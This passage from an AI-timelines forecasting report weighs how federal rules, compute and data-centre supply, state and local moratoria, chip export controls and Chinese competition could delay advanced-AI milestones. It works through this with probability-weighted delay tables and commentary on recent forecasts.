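| Assuming weights are independent of AI progress | The rule is equally common in the fastest and slowest runs, and the mean delay is 0.28 years instead of about 0.16 |
| False precision | The forecast gives a policy effect to the nearest week, although a plausible change to one input would move it by months |

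The test for milestones already passed has an exception, because companies may react to a rule before it takes effect. A forecaster who expects an early reaction should model it as a change in speed starting on the date of the vote.

False precision is the hardest of these errors to avoid, because the arithmetic is exact. Under the earlier assumptions about how quickly laws take effect, the chance of a cap in 2030 ranged from zero to about 33%, so the mean delay in the example would range from zero to almost six months. The baseline is just as uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC moved more than a year earlier between December 2025 and the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, a shift several times as large as the 0.28-year delay. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to three times its historical rate. A forecaster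 can calculate with exact numbers, but should describe the delay in the example as "a few months" and the 76% as "about three in four".

Rounding doesn't help if the scenarios leave out an important possibility. In December 2007, the most pessimistic of the Federal Reserve Board's domestic scenarios had the economy shrinking by 0.4% in 2008, against growth of 1.3% in the baseline. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) find that the scenarios gave only limited coverage of the danger just before the financial crisis, and suggest adding a "backstop", a deliberately wide distribution for outcomes that the named scenarios miss. The five policy regimes cover every legal possibility, but the slowdowns assigned to them may not cover every effect, so a forecaster could give a few per cent of the weight to a much wider range of dates.

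### What to publish

A forecast should include the no-slowdown dates, the dates under each regime, the combined dates and the weights. For the worked example, which uses the same 20% weight in every future, a short table is enough.

| Forecast | Weight | Arrival by start of 2030 | Arrival by start of 2032 | Arrival by start of 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | – | 60% | 80% | 100% | 2029.5 |
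| Current rules continue | 80% | 60% | 80% | 100% | 2029.5 |
| Half speed from 2030 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 2029.5 |
| Combined | 100% | 60% | 76% | 96% | 2029.5 |

The first two rows are identical because the example assumes that current rules cause no further slowdown. They would differ slightly if, for example, new audits under existing state laws took up research time. Publishing the weights lets a reader who thinks the rule has a 40% chance recalculate the combined figure for 2032 as 72% without rerunning the model. If the chance of a rule depends on AI progress, forecasters also have to state whether they calculated each regime's row using only the futures in which that regime occurs or by imposing it on all futures. In the earlier example, that choice would change the rule's figure for 2032 from 75% to 60%.

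The separate rows are also more useful to officials than the combined one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they don't show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different policies. An official deciding whether to support the half-speed rule needs to compare that rule's row with the row for current rules, because the combined forecast already includes a guess about what the government will do.

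One table isn't enough if forecasters disagree about the baseline. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon trend can lead to vastly different predictions, and Naam argues that the best-known forecasts are far too aggressive. If all five dates in the example were two years later, the mean delay caused by the 2030 rule would rise to 0.52 years, the same as if the rule started in 2028 with the original dates. Adrian and colleagues deal with a similar disagreement by reporting results under each candidate forecast and treating the spread as a measure of robustness. An AI forecaster could publish one table for a fast baseline and another for a slow one.

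The forecaster should also publish what would lead to a revision. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, or can independently complete software projects that last several weeks. Policy weights need similar triggers, such as a committee vote, a court ruling or a serious incident. A single event may change both the baseline and the weights. If a new measurement showed that AI was advancing faster, for instance, the forecaster would move the no-slowdown dates earlier, raise the chance of a strict rule and run the simulation again.

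## Whether federal policy matters less than compute supply, chip exports and foreign competition

In the worked example, a 20% chance of a half-speed rule delays the milestone by only about three months on average. An effect that small raises the question of whether forecasters should model federal policy or focus on chips, electricity and Chinese AI instead.

### The argument and who makes it

The strongest argument that federal policy matters less starts from the premise that Republican and Democratic administrations have both left frontier AI training free of binding limits. A strict federal rule is unlikely soon, because President Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and most laws take time to come into force. Even if one passed, Chinese developers would keep working, so the rule would delay the world's first advanced AI by less than it delayed American companies. Meanwhile, the pace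 of research depends on how many chips companies can buy, how much electricity they can get and how much money they can raise.

No prominent author appears to defend the whole view that federal policy matters less than compute supply, chip exports and foreign competition, but several organizations hold parts of it. The Cato Institute thinks federal debate on AI is likely to stall under divided government, and that a California or New York law could in practice regulate AI nationwide. The AI Futures Project thinks US rules can lengthen timelines by at most a year or so unless China regulates too. Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow the growth of compute, whatever Congress does.

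Some of these people would reject the conclusion. The AI Futures Project campaigns for domestic rules because it considers a year's delay valuable, and Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap on research compute could delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Opponents of regulation also often assume that federal rules matter. When David Sacks warns that excessive regulation could make the US lose its lead over China, he implies that rules could slow American companies by many months.

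Opinions also differ on how soon rules might come. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) cites Time magazine's view that sweeping federal regulation isn't close. It also cites Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, which argues that strict liability for developers or a pause on new data centres could now be under consideration.

### What the trend across two administrations shows

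The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) seems to support the argument. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and finds growth of 14 points a year since then, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason.

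Nothing similar happened in January 2025, when Trump succeeded Joe Biden. The record rose from 142.7 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a little over 13 points a year. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5, it rose by about 15 points a year. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up before the change of president, by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers).

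This is good evidence that a new training method mattered more than the change of president. But we can learn very little from it about the effects of binding rules, because neither president imposed one on training. Biden's most ambitious chip export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in his last days in office, and no one enforced it. The government's June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to two finished models and didn't limit training.

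The data would also be too weak to reveal the effect of a mild rule. Only two of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records came out before Trump took office, so there is almost no reasoning-era trend under Biden to compare with the later one. The 90% confidence interval for Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress. A rule that slowed AI progress by 3% would reduce the yearly ECI gain by less than half a point. A rule that halved the pace would reduce the gain by about seven points in its first year, which would probably be detectable.

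Policies that affect data centres take even longer to appear in the scores. A permit that a federal agency speeds up in 2025 might lead to a working data centre in 2027 and a better model after that. ECI scores up to mid-2026 therefore can't show whether Trump's support for construction made any difference.

### Why compute growth might slow

Epoch AI's case for slower growth is that investors are likely to pay for compute in smaller steps and check the returns before each new one, because nobody knows how much money a thousandfold increase would earn. Each check takes longer as projects get bigger, because companies have to wait for larger data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of these lead times, which run from the start of a project to the deployment of the AI model it was for.

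| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

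In mid-2025, OpenAI had roughly $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. But Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, and it expects these longer lead times to postpone the $1 trillion mark to around 2035.

That increase is about 67-fold, or a little under two tenfold steps, so adding one year for each step would delay it only to 2032. The 2035 estimate is later because the delays accumulate as compute grows, and it implies that compute would grow at roughly half its earlier rate. Epoch AI also says that lead times might lengthen by only four months per step, and notes that xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects usually take one to two years.

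The effect on AI could arrive later than the effect on construction. Epoch AI thought companies could keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving those runs a bigger share of their total compute. But a company can only do this until training takes most of its compute, and its other experiments would have to shrink.

### What the 2026 forecasts show

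So far, construction in the US hasn't slowed. Goldman Sachs expected US data-centre capacity to reach 64 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2026 and 90 GW a year later, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* (2026). In November, it forecast that another 52 GW could come online in 2028 (CNA's *Goldman says US data center boom through 2028 will lift power*), almost three times the 18 GW it expected for 2026. Together, these forecasts put growth at about 41% in 2027 and 58% in 2028, so it would speed up in the years when longer lead times should start to slow it.

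The forecasts count every kind of data centre, not just those that train frontier models. The 2028 figure is also much less certain than the one for 2027. Head Topics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026) reports that construction hasn't begun on roughly half of the capacity due in 2028. Goldman also expects only 50–60% of planned capacity to start on schedule, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* (2026). Goldman cites electricity prices and shortages of equipment and labour, among other reasons, and some projects may wait up to seven years for a grid connection.

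Money doesn't seem to be the main limit yet. CoinGape reports a Goldman estimate that investment in AI infrastructure could reach $8 trillion over four to five years. If one company accounted for an eighth of that, it would have spent $1 trillion by about 2031, close to the date Epoch AI calculated without longer lead times. But the $8 trillion figure is the top of Goldman's range, and investors could still lose confidence.

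Chip supply is harder to expand quickly. Nvidia says its order backlog is large enough to replace any sales it loses to export rules, which means customers want more advanced chips than it can make. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Memory chips, which AI processors need in large quantities, come from similarly complex factories, so a memory shortage could also last for years.

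For a timeline model, this suggests little slowdown in compute through 2027, some risk of one in 2028 and a much larger risk after that. Epoch AI's argument may be right about the direction but wrong about the timing.

### Supply is partly a federal decision

Federal policy partly determines compute supply, so the two are not separate causes. Trump's Executive Order 14318, signed in July 2025, speeds up environmental reviews and permits for data-centre projects that cost more than $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI, so a less helpful administration could delay a power plant or chip factory for longer than it takes to build.

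The federal government has also decided how to divide scarce chips between countries. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports were allowed only if they didn't reduce the production capacity available to American customers and didn't exceed half the quantity that US customers received. A 25% tariff applied to the chips when they passed through the US on their way to China.

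Tariffs and permits act through compute supply, so they belong in the baseline and not in the five policy regimes.

### Chip exports and Chinese compute

The newest export rule, released by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on 16 November 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips outside China. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Exporters are also presumed to need a licence if a data centre won't say who its customers are.

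Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the US and the required reports are filed. The same rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

US restrictions on China's remote access to AI chips could remove a large part of its compute supply. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Losing a third of its compute would set China back by about four months if that compute would otherwise triple each year.

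If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, losing a third of its compute would slow China's own AI research by only 18%. In Gan's model, that adds about a month to China's 12-month catch-up time, because most of China's progress comes from learning from American companies.

In practice, China would probably lose less than a third. The department will decide licence applications case by case, and the rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Smuggling may also continue. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow them to buy.

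China's own policy limits its compute too. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved their import. Nvidia then stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. A forecaster who modelled only the American rules would have expected those chips to be in use.

American policy may also change again. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the US might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. The current trade truce between the two countries lasts until 10 January 2027.

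### Chip exports and American progress

There appears to be no published estimate of how much export controls speed up or slow down American AI. The most relevant evidence is about Nvidia's sales. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the backlog would prevent any overall loss.

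If Kress is right, other customers will buy the chips that Chinese companies would have rented, and American developers might progress slightly faster. If Jefferies is right, Nvidia will have less money for research and new production, but American developers won't have fewer chips next year. Either way, the effect on US timelines is probably no more than a month. China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures, which could make the effect larger.

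Export controls therefore mainly affect the foreign date. They affect the world date most when a US rule has slowed American companies and a Chinese company might overtake them without the controls.

### The November votes on data centres

State and local governments also influence compute supply. In November, voters across the country approved 44 local measures restricting data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The Ohio Capital Journal counted 47 measures on ballots, with one community voting in favour of data centres and two results undecided at the time (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026)). International Business Times puts the count lower, at more than 30.

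In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters supported a ban on data centres larger than 25 MW. Goldman expects the average new data-centre building to use 49 MW in 2028, so a 25 MW limit would exclude most large AI projects. Campaigners want to put a similar statewide limit on the 2027 ballot. But projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

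Earlier local bans had little effect on total US data-centre capacity. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, checked individual projects against more than 300 local moratoriums before the election. About 21 GW of planned capacity lay in the affected areas, but the moratoriums would probably delay only 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). That is about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027.

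Most moratoriums only stop local officials from accepting new applications. They don't cancel earlier approvals, and a short one may expire before a project needs its next permit. In other cases, a shortage of equipment would have delayed the project anyway. SemiAnalysis's and Goldman's forecasts for 2027 differ by about 12 GW, five times the capacity that the moratoriums delay.

Statewide limits could be much more effective. The audit left out Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres during a review of the electricity grid. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium. Texas and Virginia together account for 36% of the capacity Goldman expects in 2028.

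### Where the 45% estimate comes from

After the election, two outlets reported that moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre capacity. International Business Times attributes the figure to Goldman Sachs, which it says told investors to expect "short-term data center moratoria", but the article doesn't name a Goldman document. CoinGape uses the figure in its headline without explaining it, and CNA's accounts of Goldman's October and November notes don't mention it.

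There are at least two possible explanations for the 45% figure. It may be the midpoint of the 40–50% of capacity that will be late if Goldman expects 50–60% to start on schedule. In that case, the delays would have many causes, not only the politics named in the headline. Alternatively, Goldman may have added up the capacity planned in states whose new governors favour a moratorium.

*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, gives a similar number, describing six victorious governors as a threat to "the 41 percent of America’s data centers awaiting construction". This could mean that 41% of planned data centres are in those six states, or that 41% of all American data centres haven't been built yet, so it can't confirm the 45%.

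Even if the 45% figure is right, only some of the affected capacity would be delayed. In the SemiAnalysis audit, only 11% of the capacity in moratorium areas was likely to be late. If the same ratio applied to the 45%, about 5% of planned capacity nationwide would be delayed. Statewide rules might stop a larger fraction, since a developer can't avoid them by moving to the next town.

A rough calculation gives the effect on timelines. If AI compute triples each year, two-thirds of the compute available at the end of a year is new, so losing 45% of the new capacity would leave companies with 30% less compute than expected. In Gan's model, a permanent 30% loss at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone delays top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) by about two months. Losing 5% of the new capacity would delay it by less than a week.

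### Comparing the factors fairly

To compare the factors in the same way, the table gives the most extreme plausible case for each and the chance that it occurs. It would be wrong to compare the average effect of federal policy, which includes many futures with no new rule, with the effect of a severe chip shortage that may never happen.

The table assumes that American companies would reach AC at the start of 2030 and TED-AI 18 months later. Delays are in months and apply to the world date for TED-AI. Delays marked "J" are judgements, and the others come from the models and calculations described earlier. The expected delay is the chance multiplied by the extreme delay, which assumes the factor otherwise has no effect.

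| Factor | Plausible range | Chance of the extreme | Delay at the extreme | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute supply | Unchanged, or half the expected rate from 2029 | 30% (J) | 16–30 | 5–9 |
| State and local limits on data centres | A few late projects, or 45% of a year's additions lost | 15% (J) | 2 | 0.3 |
| National ban on new data centres | No ban, or research compute frozen at its AC level | 2% (J) | 14 | 0.3 |
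| Export controls, through their effect on US companies | Slightly faster or slightly slower progress | 10% (J) | 1 (J) | About 0 |
| Federal audits | No slowdown, or 3% slower | 50% (J) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Federal approval of models | Release only, or a 90-day wait before work on each new model | 5% (J) | 9 | 0.5 |
| Federal cap on research compute | No cap, or a 10% share | 16% (J) | 10 | 1.6 |
| Permanent US halt | No halt, or a halt from AC | 3% (J) | 30 | 0.9 |
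| Verified international agreement | No agreement, or a three-year pause | 5% (J) | 22 | 1.1 |
| Foreign competition | China depends on US progress, or matches US compute and doesn't need it | 10% (J) | −4 | −0.4 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's assumption that compute growth could halve, but starts the slowdown in 2029 because current forecasts show strong growth through 2028. The last year of progress before AC would then take two years, which adds 12 months. The 18 months after AC would lengthen by four or five months in Gan's model, or by 18 months if progress stays proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. The chances of a cap and a halt add up to the 19% from the earlier probability tree, and the split between them is a judgement. The 5% for an agreement is the bottom of the range Plan A gives for its own proposal.

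On these numbers, slower compute growth adds five to nine months on average, while the five regulatory rows, from audits to an international agreement, add a little over four months in total. Compute supply does matter more, as the argument claims, but only by a factor of about two at most. The two expected delays would be about equal if the chance of a supply slowdown were 15% instead of 30%.

The choice of model also matters. Most of the lower estimate for compute supply comes from the year before AC. Between AC and TED-AI, a cap on research compute has about twice the effect of halving compute growth in Gan's model. Someone who expects AI to do most of the research should therefore give federal limits more weight in that period than someone who expects progress to follow compute.

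Foreign competition has a small expected effect because it can only shorten a delay that already exists. If China had as much compute as the US and didn't need to learn from the US, the policies in the five regulatory rows would add less than one month of delay instead of four. This is the strongest part of the case against domestic rules, although Gan's baseline and available estimates of Chinese compute both suggest that China is far from that position.

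If a strong Chinese competitor would reduce the effect of American rules on the world date, it would also reduce the effect of American power shortages. A lack of electricity in Texas, for example, would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A worldwide shortage of memory or advanced chips would slow both countries.

### A small average and a large possible effect

In the table, a permanent US halt delays the expected date of TED-AI by less than a month because a halt is unlikely. If it happened, it would delay TED-AI by 30 months, which matches the upper estimate for a severe slowdown in compute growth. Audits also have a small average effect, but that is because they would hardly slow research even if they were certain to happen.

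Leaving out the audits and the halt would not change a forecast's central estimate much. Someone who has to prepare for different outcomes can safely leave out only the audits, because a 3% chance of a 30-month delay from the halt can change the 95th percentile even though the median stays the same.

New evidence would also change the rows at different speeds. A serious incident could double the chance of a cap within weeks, while forecasts of compute supply for the next year or two change slowly because companies have already started building. SemiAnalysis reports that 22 GW of the 38 GW due in 2027 is under construction and that developers have financed most of the rest.

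The table would look very different for an earlier milestone. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, companies will mostly rely on data centres they are already building, so neither a fall in investment nor a new federal statute would change the date much. An immediate executive order or a voluntary pause could still delay it.
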